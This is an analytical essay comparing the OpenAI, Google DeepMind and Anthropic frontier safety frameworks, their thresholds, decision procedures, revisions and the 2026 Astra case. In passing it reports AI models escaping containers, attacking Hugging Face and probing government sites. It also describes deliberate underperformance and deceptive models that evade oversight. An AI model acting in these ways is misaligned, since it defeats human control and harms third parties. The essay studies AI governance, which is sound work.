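Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than the existing framework. On 1 September, OpenAI was still using the 2025 definition of Critical.

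### From a test result to a decision at OpenAI

OpenAI describes a procedure with six main steps:

1. Staff run automated tests whose scores stand in for the dangerous capability. They decide in advance which score would suggest that a model has reached a threshold, and they test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as laboratory trials or testing by outside experts.
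3. If the model has crossed, staff report on how severe harm could come about, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or proposes better safeguards or different conditions of release.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board itself can reverse it.

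The scores that staff choose in advance are not binding. The group reaches a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, so it can decide that a model with a high score is below the threshold. That may be the right decision if the test was poor, but it also means that a result staff expected to trigger the threshold may not do so.

The company's leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can act without the group. OpenAI also asks the group to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk. Under the procedure, only the board can overrule the chief executive.

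Who does the testing is partly in dispute. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Under the framework, OpenAI brings in outside testers when it thinks a model warrants it and suitable testers are available. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November 2026, in which four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The 2025 procedure lets outsiders give their views but not vote.

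### Google's two kinds of threshold

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the rules for Google DeepMind's models. Its main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, are the minimum capabilities at which a model without safeguards would pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April 2026, version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels for risks that are "significant" but not severe. Google gives no number of deaths or dollars to separate significant risks from severe ones.

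The levels cover four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and AI research combined with misalignment. Google keeps a threshold for the kind of risk that OpenAI dropped, although it calls that threshold exploratory.

Google commits to a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It reassesses a later version only if the model has gained meaningful new abilities that could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. Between assessments, it uses "alert thresholds", set slightly below the Critical levels, to detect when a model may soon reach one. An alert leads to a response plan, which usually adds safeguards. If Google thinks the model is still far from the Critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may instead move the alert threshold.

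Once a model reaches a Critical level, staff must write a safety case showing that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google may release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" has accepted the safety case. Google says it has clearly allocated responsibility for these decisions, but it does not name the body, its members or the person who can overrule it. OpenAI is much more open about who makes these decisions and who can overrule them.

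For misuse, Google only requires safeguards on the model's behaviour and use before external release. Staff can use the model internally and train it further without them, as long as Google considers the model adequately protected against theft. Google has no instruction to halt training like the one in OpenAI's framework.

### Misalignment and AI research

Google used to treat misalignment as a separate, exploratory risk. Google now combines it with AI research, because a model that speeds up research could make every other AI risk harder to manage. The combined area has three levels:

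- **Stealth and situational awareness** is a Tracked level. A model reaches it when it understands its circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".
- **Research acceleration** is a Critical level. A model reaches it when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past.
- **Research automation** is also Critical. A model reaches it when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

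The stealth level is worded cautiously, since it applies until Google can rule the danger out. But a model that is good at deceiving people and mediocre at research reaches only this level, which does not require a safety case. Instead, Google reviews the risk periodically and adds safeguards, such as chain-of-thought monitoring, if it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable.

Google can also accept such a model if it judges the model "very unlikely" to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. That judgment faces the problem Anthropic described in 2023, that a deceptive model and an aligned one may behave alike in tests. This level covers models that can evade oversight, for which evidence of good behaviour is weakest.

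The acceleration level describes something that has already happened, so it may be recognized too late. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement has a similar problem. A model can reach it by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and sustaining that pace for several months. About three generations of models would appear in three months, before anyone could say that the condition had been met. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and adds a leading one, a research agent better than any human scientist. Either triggers the halt, so the framework does not depend on the lagging indicator alone.

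### Security that depends on rivals

For each Critical level, Google recommends how well a developer should protect a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Google uses a scale from the research institute RAND and recommends a little more than level 2 for the misuse thresholds, level 3 for research acceleration and level 4 for research automation.

Google adds that some safeguards protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations have similar ones. This is right, since a thief who cannot get into Google can steal a comparable model from a less careful developer. But strong security at one company still delays thieves, especially if that company has the best model.

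The remark also allows Google to accept less than the recommended security level if its security matches or exceeds what other developers apply to similar models. If every developer used this test, each could cite the others' security to justify its own, and none would have to improve first. Google stresses that the whole field must adopt the level 4 recommendation, but it doesn't say it would stop developing a model covered by that recommendation if the field did not.

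### One model under both procedures

A model that can break into the networks of ordinary companies without help probably reaches OpenAI's High threshold, which covers a model "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". A tester can check for this ability directly by building a network with decent protection and having the model attack it without help.

A model reaches Google's single Critical level for cyberattacks if it gives attackers "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Test results help determine this, but someone also has to estimate how much more damage attackers would do with the model than without generative AI, so two careful analysts could watch the same break-in and disagree about whether the model had reached the level.

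The table shows each step the model goes through in both procedures, with quotation marks around the words that someone inside the company has to interpret.

| Step | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to test | Test if the model has a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't cover | Test before the first external release, then again after "meaningful new capabilities" |
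| Decide whether it has crossed | Make a "holistic judgment", informed by scores chosen in advance | Decide whether the help to attackers is "sufficient" and the harm "severe" |
| Protect it from theft | Apply "appropriate" controls from a published list | Apply slightly more than RAND's level 2, or whatever Google considers "adequate" |
| Use it inside the company | Add safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale" use | Add none for misuse; other rules may apply if the model also reaches a research or misalignment level |
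| Release it | Show that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Show in a safety case that the remaining risk is "acceptable" |
| Train it further | Continue with High security controls | Continue if security is "adequate" |

Suppose the model's safeguards block 97 of every 100 attempts to get help with a serious attack. One panel could call that sufficient, because few criminals are persistent and the company can ban those who are. Another could reply that an attacker who tries 1,000 times will succeed about 30 times. Both panels would be following OpenAI's rules, and Google's rules would allow the same disagreement about what is acceptable.

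If further training then enabled the model to find unknown flaws in well-protected operating systems and exploit them unaided, it would be Critical under OpenAI's framework, and the instruction to halt would apply. Google's framework has no higher level for cyberattacks. Google would probably have to reassess the stronger model before release and might need a new safety case, but the framework would not stop it from training the model further.

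### The frameworks and the four questions

Applied to the two frameworks, the four questions give mixed answers.

| Question | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Does it forbid some action? | Yes. OpenAI may not release a High model, or develop a Critical one, without sufficient safeguards | Yes, but mainly external release and some high-risk internal uses. Further training requires only adequate security |
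| Does it name the trigger in advance? | It describes the capabilities fairly precisely, but not how well safeguards must work | It describes the capabilities more loosely and does not say how well safeguards must work |
| Can anyone see the trigger in time? | Usually, if tests bring out everything the model can do | Alert thresholds help, but the research acceleration level becomes visible only afterwards |
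| Does it hold when its author wants to waive it? | The chief executive can accept the remaining risk, and the board can reverse the decision | An unnamed internal body decides |

Both frameworks do better than the companies' general strategy statements, in which no test result leads to an obligation. At first, they also avoid much of the trouble with Anthropic's three scenarios, because a company can discover that its model is good at hacking without knowing how hard alignment is. The same problem arises when the company wants to lift the restriction, because it must then show that its safeguards work. For a misaligned model, this depends on questions about alignment that nobody has answered.

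A model could also hide its abilities. When a model is found to be deliberately underperforming, OpenAI suggests finding a test that overcomes this or assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. This rule is sensible, but it applies only if OpenAI detects the underperformance.

### How much assurance is enough

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company strengthened its requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, says the new version is clearly better than the old one. It praises OpenAI for clarifying how tests and safeguards fit together and for addressing misaligned models used inside the company. But it finds that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and it concludes that the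 framework "isn't much of a commitment".

Both descriptions are fair. OpenAI now specifies what kinds of evidence its staff must collect, so it would break its own rules if it skipped the report on safeguards. But it doesn't specify how good the evidence has to be. The Safety Advisory Group must be "confident" before it recommends release, but OpenAI doesn't say how confident.

The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also objects that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. The first objection needs a small qualification, because OpenAI says it may respond to models that can act alone for long periods with a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that is High or Critical in any category. Of the two measures, only the cybersecurity rule is a requirement.

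OpenAI's own examples show why the missing level of assurance matters. To argue that a misaligned model will not cause severe harm, the company can rely on one or more of five claims:

- the model cannot act autonomously
- it reliably applies human values
- it reliably follows instructions
- people and other AI systems will catch it if it misbehaves
- it lacks the access it would need to do harm

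OpenAI names evidence that would count against the claim about instructions, such as a model trying to escape its container, which its models did in the summer of 2026. But the company can respond to such a result by relying more on monitoring or restricted access. Layered protection is good engineering because a system can stay safe when one layer fails. However, unless OpenAI says how much protection each layer must provide, no single failure has to defeat the argument for release.

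Google similarly concedes that assessments under its framework "will often involve some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. It also wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". Google's staff therefore decide how likely harm is, how much of it is acceptable and what is worth giving up to prevent it, and outsiders cannot see who makes the decision.

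OpenAI has since suggested the same kind of rule for the whole industry. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would also require developers to demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Downes (2026), in a short commentary of the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, since a requirement to demonstrate anything before proceeding puts the burden of proof on the developer. The requirement's strength would depend on who judged the demonstration and what they could reject.

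### Whether numbers would be better

A defender of both companies can reply that fixed numbers would create false precision. Developers do not yet know how to measure dangerous capabilities well. OpenAI treats every test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of it after release. A score that looks safe may therefore be out of date within months. A fixed pass mark could also encourage developers to train models for the test, which might raise the score without making the model safer.

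OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* supports this reply. The company wants developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigor of those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. Frontier developers always have to assess a system that nobody has used before, without the kind of evidence that aircraft manufacturers get from thousands of flights by nearly identical planes.

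This is a good argument against one permanent number for every model, but a weaker reason for publishing none, because OpenAI already uses numbers internally. Its staff choose indicative test scores in advance. For every safeguard, they also choose how to measure how well it works and an "efficacy threshold" it must meet. OpenAI does not say in the framework how strict these thresholds must be, or whether staff must set them before seeing the results. It could publish these numbers for each model and explain any changes it makes for the next one.

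A rule can also be strict without any number. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European law. It accompanies the Preparedness Framework and covers harm on a smaller scale, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI reports there that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Uncertainty then leads to more safeguards, the opposite of what critics of the three scenarios fear.

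Much of the document uses the same terms as the older framework. OpenAI deploys a model if the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels", and makes a "holistic judgment" about whether the model has reached a threshold. But it also commits to writing down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". This is close to what the critics asked for, because it requires the company to say in advance what would show that it was wrong. The document does not commit OpenAI to publishing those conditions. If OpenAI published them before each release, outsiders could check whether any had occurred, even if they never learned what percentage OpenAI regards as sufficient.

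## Whether the rules hold when their authors can rewrite them

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all reserve the right to revise their safety frameworks. Even if a framework forbids something and names a visible trigger, it could therefore fail to restrain the company, which can change the text before the trigger occurs. Past revisions provide some evidence of how likely that is, because each company once wrote a rule for holding back a dangerous model and later changed it.

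### OpenAI's lost ceiling

OpenAI (2023) published its first Preparedness Framework, which it called a beta, in December 2023. Staff rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below, and could develop it further only if it scored high or below.

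Those limits applied to a model's score with safeguards in place, although staff also ran the same tests on a version without them. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk, which is true only if the risk is measured with safeguards. Under the beta, OpenAI could have sold a model able to help a novice make a biological weapon, provided its safeguards brought the score down to medium. One way to do this, according to the beta, was to restrict access to trusted parties.

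Version 2, from April 2025, lets OpenAI release the same model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, calls this "a rather large retreat" but also says it is not a functional change, because both versions require safeguards for high risk. Both do allow release with safeguards, but version 2 changed the standard those safeguards must meet. Under the beta, a model had to stay within the written description of "medium" risk even when testers tried their hardest to get round its safeguards. In cybersecurity, a medium model might more than double an attacker's speed at key tasks, while a high one could find valuable flaws in well-defended systems without help. OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels because they played no operational part in its work, but it had also used medium to define what was safe enough to release.

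OpenAI has both loosened and tightened the thresholds themselves. In the beta, a model was critical in cybersecurity if it could exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". Version 2 tightened this by requiring only "many hardened real-world critical systems", which is easier for a model to reach. In 2026, OpenAI designated its Astra model Critical after it broke into a well-protected browser and operating system, a small part of all software. Astra might also have qualified under the beta, which had a second test for new kinds of attack, but the older wording would have given OpenAI more room to argue that it didn't.

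OpenAI raised the threshold for rating a model's AI research abilities as critical. Under the beta, a model was critical if it could discover and confirm a doubling of computing efficiency by itself, or if it could copy itself and survive outside the company. Version 2 requires a research agent better than any human scientist, or a sustained fivefold speed-up. OpenAI made self-replication a subject for research, saying that nobody understood the threat well enough to track it. Mowshowitz regards each of the old conditions as an emergency.

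The beta also had thresholds for persuasion. A model rated high could match the influence of a "country-wide change agent", and one rated critical could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI removed the category in version 2 because it did not fit criteria introduced in the same revision. One of these is that the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Mowshowitz objects that people under a very persuasive model's influence might not want a remedy, but a safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is hard to test before release and that OpenAI's terms of service are a reasonable place to deal with it.

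Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their systems approached those risks. When OpenAI explained the change, it did not say how persuasive its models had become.

The new version also loosened some checks. In the beta, OpenAI promised independent audits of test results, but version 2 leaves outside testing to the company's discretion. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, though he was glad overall to see an update. But OpenAI also added safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of models with High cyber capability.

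### Google's disappearing hold

In version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind (2024) said that if a model reached a warning threshold before the right safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests. The second option weakened the promise, but both were meant to keep any model from reaching a critical level without appropriate security.

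Google DeepMind (2025) softened this in version 2.0, writing that its response plan "may involve" a hold. Google removed the sentence in version 3.0, and version 3.1 does not restore it. Other provisions also changed across these versions.

| Subject | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Would hold release or development, or add protocols | May hold release or development | No mention of a hold | No mention of a hold |
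| When to test | Aims for every sixfold rise in effective computation and every three months of fine-tuning | "Regularly" | Before first external release, then after material gains | The same, but only for gains that could undermine the earlier case |
| First AI-research threshold | For example, algorithms improve 3 times as fast | For example, AI progresses at twice the 2020–2024 rate | Progress is "substantially" faster than in the past | Unchanged |
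| Misaligned models | Left for future work | Two levels, with monitoring at the first | Two levels, for illustration only | One level, with periodic risk reviews |
| Who approves | Names no body | Names three internal councils | An unnamed "governance function" | An unnamed "governance function" |

Google tightened the framework in several places. In version 3.0 it added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework, and required safety cases before large-scale internal use of models that reach its AI-research thresholds. In version 3.1 it added thresholds for lesser risks and recommended stronger security against theft. It also replaced its illustrative approach to misalignment with a level that triggers reviews. A smaller edit removed "for example" from the conditions for accepting a risk, which leaves less room for grounds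 that Google has not listed.

Google only recommends the higher security standard and keeps the option of accepting less, although Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* says the company "commits to" it.

The losses are harder to notice. Google replaced numerical examples with adverbs and stopped naming the councils that approved its response plans. It also removed the second misalignment level, which covered models able to undermine human control even while someone monitored their output. Google had said it was researching what to do about such models. Meanwhile, OpenAI found that its models' reasoning had become harder to monitor. Google also used to promise to update the framework every year and now promises to review it, but this change matters less.

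Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain the additions in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* and say that Google has sharpened its definitions. They do not mention the hold, so a reader would have to compare the versions line by line to discover that Google had removed it.

### Anthropic's withdrawn commitment to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, six months after its essay on the three scenarios. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

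This was a better answer to the unfalsifiability objection than anything in the essay. Anthropic would have had to stop regardless of how hard alignment was, unless it used an exception for careless rivals. Version 1.0 let it loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless actor. Versions 2.0 to 2.2 let it lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

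Anthropic withdrew the commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Version 3.4 keeps the change. It took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to still be in force in December. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do alone from what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic will argue for the industry measures, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

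Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. It gave up the rule because it expected a conflict, before the rule had forced it to stop.

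The timing of Anthropic's policy change looks suspicious. Two weeks before the change, on 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an AI-research threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than the company liked. If the model had crossed the threshold, the old policy would have required Anthropic to identify the risks from a misaligned model and explain how it had reduced them.

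However, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold, so it was not trying to avoid writing the explanation. Version 3.0 then required regular risk reports but dropped the general duty to stop if Anthropic could not reduce the risks enough.

Anthropic still has a narrower duty to delay development and deployment as needed if two conditions hold: it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate its research or dramatically speed up AI progress, and it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But CA23, the critic who inferred Anthropic's plan from its conduct, expected Anthropic's lead to be less than a month, in which case the second condition may never hold. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack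 the information to tell whether that condition holds. It has made further commitments for cases where it can be confident that other developers are following the industry recommendations.

In version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Any company has that freedom, so the clarification restricts nothing. Amodei said in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not build AI safely. That statement of intent does not bind Anthropic either, because the policy no longer includes a general obligation to stop. On paper, OpenAI's instruction to halt work on a Critical model is now stronger than any promise Anthropic makes that does not depend on what its rivals do.

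Anthropic's smaller revisions have loosened some of its rules and strengthened others. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it extended the testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed testing. In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that the security standard for its third safety level had to cover, and called the change minor. In April 2026 it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers.

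### The competitor clause

Anthropic's rewrite turned its concern about rivals from an exception into the basis of the policy. OpenAI had added a similar exception, a competitor clause, in version 2 ten months earlier. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for that capability, but only if it meets four conditions:

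- It has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, responded to the new framework by telling Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the clause as a sign that none of the company's safety promises was "carved in stone".

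The argument for the clause is that safeguards on one model prevent little harm if a criminal can get the same help from another. A company that states this condition in advance is more honest than one that leaves it out. But a company can have such a clause and still rewrite the rule. Anthropic's policy had included a general exception in case rivals were careless since October 2024, yet in 2026 Anthropic withdrew the whole commitment and gave the prospect of careless rivals as its reason.

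The clause's weakness is that OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions. The word "meaningfully" is especially open to interpretation when several companies reason the same way. Suppose ten developers relax their safeguards in turn, and each raises the overall risk by 2 percent, which it considers too little to matter. Together they raise it by about 22 percent. The last condition requires OpenAI to stay more careful than its rivals, but it still lets the least careful developer determine how far OpenAI may relax its safeguards.

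OpenAI can also take rivals into account less visibly. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. OpenAI does not have to announce that this influenced the decision, or show that its own safeguards are better.

Google's provisions resemble this second route. Google can conclude that its model adds little risk because similar public models have few safeguards, and it does not promise to tell anyone. Its rule on security has also become looser. In version 2.0, Google could recommend less protection if its model was much like widely available ones that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Since version 3.0, it can do so if similar public models have weaker security, whether or not those models have caused harm.

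Anthropic has the strictest procedure for such arguments. If a comparison with rivals plays a major part in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. The report must set out how Anthropic compares with competitors, what the world gains if it continues, and what it has done to warn the public. Anthropic also promises to say when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total.

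OpenAI's clause is therefore better described as a genuine condition than as a loophole. It requires a public announcement and a comparison that others can dispute, and OpenAI did not cite the clause when it explained why Astra was safe enough to release. A company that wanted to escape its commitments could more easily rewrite the framework.

### When the companies changed their rules

If companies relaxed rules only when a model was about to break them, the dates would show it. The record is more mixed.

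| Change | Was a model near the threshold? | Direction | Did the company explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops persuasion, April 2025 | OpenAI did not say | Looser | Yes, it fell outside the new criteria |
| OpenAI replaces the medium ceiling, April 2025 | OpenAI expected High models soon | Looser standard, fuller procedure | Partly |
| OpenAI adds the competitor clause, April 2025 | OpenAI expected High models soon | Looser | Yes |
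| Google removes the hold, September 2025 | Google did not say | Looser | No |
| Google adds manipulation and internal-use rules, September 2025 | Google did not say | Tighter | Yes |
| Anthropic withdraws its pause commitment, February 2026 | Yes, for AI research | Looser | Yes |
| Google adds lower thresholds, April 2026 | Google did not say | Tighter | Yes |
| OpenAI announces an extension, August 2026 | Yes, for cybersecurity | Tighter in practice, text unchanged | Yes |

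In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity, but that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could. It released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. So it rewrote the rules before they applied, which is the right time to correct them but also when they are easiest to weaken.

OpenAI's August 2026 announcement is the best evidence that a company can respond to a crossed threshold by doing more. On 18 August, 11 days after finding it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, OpenAI announced that it would extend its framework, citing both Astra and the attack on Hugging Face. Its new monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026)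 reports that, according to Pachocki, nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated it. A developer that discovers such a mistake ought to change its rules.

But OpenAI did not update the framework's text, although it had written in version 2 that it expected to do so before any of its models reached a Critical level. As late as May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. On 1 September it designated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient under the existing framework, without mentioning a revised version. It therefore applied a Critical standard that version 2 had left for later. OpenAI did add safeguards, but until it writes them into the framework, it can drop them without publishing a new version.

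### How to revise a rule and still be bound by it

The case for revision is strong because the early frameworks were poor. OpenAI admitted in the beta version of its framework that its thresholds were "speculative". Google DeepMind's first version had no provisions for AI that acts against people. Without the ability to amend these documents, the companies would have been stuck with their mistakes. Several of the amendments also required the companies to do more.

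The companies' revisions mostly added risks to study, reports to write and reviews to hold, along with some new limits on internal use. But they also weakened or removed the clearest statements of when the companies would hold a model back. OpenAI's medium ceiling lasted 16 months, Google's statement that it "would" hold a model back or add protocols lasted less than nine months, and Anthropic's commitment to pause lasted 29 months.

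That record matters to anyone who relies on a framework to predict what a company will do. Suppose an outsider is 90 percent sure that a company will obey whatever rule is in force, but only 50 percent sure that today's rule will survive until a model triggers it. The outsider can then be only 45 percent sure that today's rule will restrain the company. Even that figure may be too high, because a company has the most reason to change a rule when obeying it would hurt the company most.

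Whether the rules hold depends partly on who can change them. Under OpenAI's beta framework, the Preparedness team had to present evidence for and against a proposed amendment, but the chief executive made the final decision, which the board could reverse. The same person therefore decided whether to release a model and whether to change the rule for releasing it. Google says only that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review its updates. Anthropic's chief executive and the official in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board must approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

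Apart from any legal limits, none of these procedures requires an outsider's consent or a waiting period. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may not learn of a weaker rule until it is already in force. A company could bind itself and still revise its rules as it learns if it applied looser rules only to models it had not yet begun to train and let stricter ones take effect immediately.

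## What the companies did when models reached the thresholds

A framework that a company can rewrite may still restrain the company when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI faced that situation in August 2026 with Astra, the first model it placed at the highest level of its Preparedness Framework. It stopped training its strongest models again in September, because of an escape rather than a threshold.

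### From the first finding to Astra's release

OpenAI was already working under restrictions when Astra's test results came in. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to execute code, then reviewed its research workloads one by one to decide which could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it planned to release.

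On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. Staff had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and assessments by experts. The company paused any work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls and strengthened protection of the model's weights. It also began monitoring Astra's reasoning whenever the model acted as an agent, including during training. OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test the model.

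Eleven days later, much of the paused work had not resumed. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that a significant number of Astra workloads were waiting to move to more secure environments, and that safety and alignment work would move first. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence about the model's alignment.

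OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. The larger runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra, so the hold delayed a successor rather than the model it was about to release. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra Critical. The model had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

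Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*, the public version will review code for security and write patches but will refuse to build a working demonstration of an attack. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access to the more advanced abilities and planned to extend that access to more defenders through its Daybreak programme.

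### What the safeguards cost

OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Of the resources this took, it quantified only the computing power for monitoring, which was roughly 20 percent of that used to run the monitored models, although the share varies a lot between workloads.

OpenAI also monitors all external use of Astra with tools, at "significant compute cost", according to its *Safety overview* (2026). A spokesperson said the company would not pass monitoring costs directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. eWeek expects tighter margins and longer waits between releases. OpenAI warned users that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, particularly long tasks and defensive security work.

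These are real burdens, and a company that regarded its safety policy as mere publicity would have tried to avoid them. OpenAI accepted them, which shows that it took the danger seriously. But its models had just attacked another company, which gave it strong reasons to tighten security whatever its framework required, so it is unclear how much of its response came from the published rule.

### What the framework required and what OpenAI chose

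The Critical threshold may not have caused OpenAI's two-week pause in training, although Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) could easily give that impression. It describes the pause as OpenAI's first in response to safety concerns and notes that the framework had committed the company to pausing development at the Critical level. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) dates the pause to July, before staff had concluded that Astra might be Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that the pause had followed the Hugging Face incident, but in August it had cited both the incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down.

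The framework is a more plausible reason for the restrictions that came after 7 August, but it gave OpenAI only a general duty and let the company decide most of what the restrictions would be.

| Step | What the 2025 framework required | What OpenAI decided |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Nothing specific, since OpenAI had not yet found that a model might be Critical | Which training to stop, and for how long |
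| Response to the finding of 7 August | Safeguards for a model that reaches the Critical level | To act while it was still unsure whether Astra had reached it |
| Hold on the largest run until 28 August | A halt until OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards and security controls | Which runs to hold and what would be enough to restart them |
| Monitoring | Sufficient safeguards during development | To monitor all use of Astra with tools |
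| Release on 3 September | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | What counted as sufficient, and who could use the advanced cyber abilities |

OpenAI's decision to act on a possibility was cautious. Anthropic had made a similar decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter third-level safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

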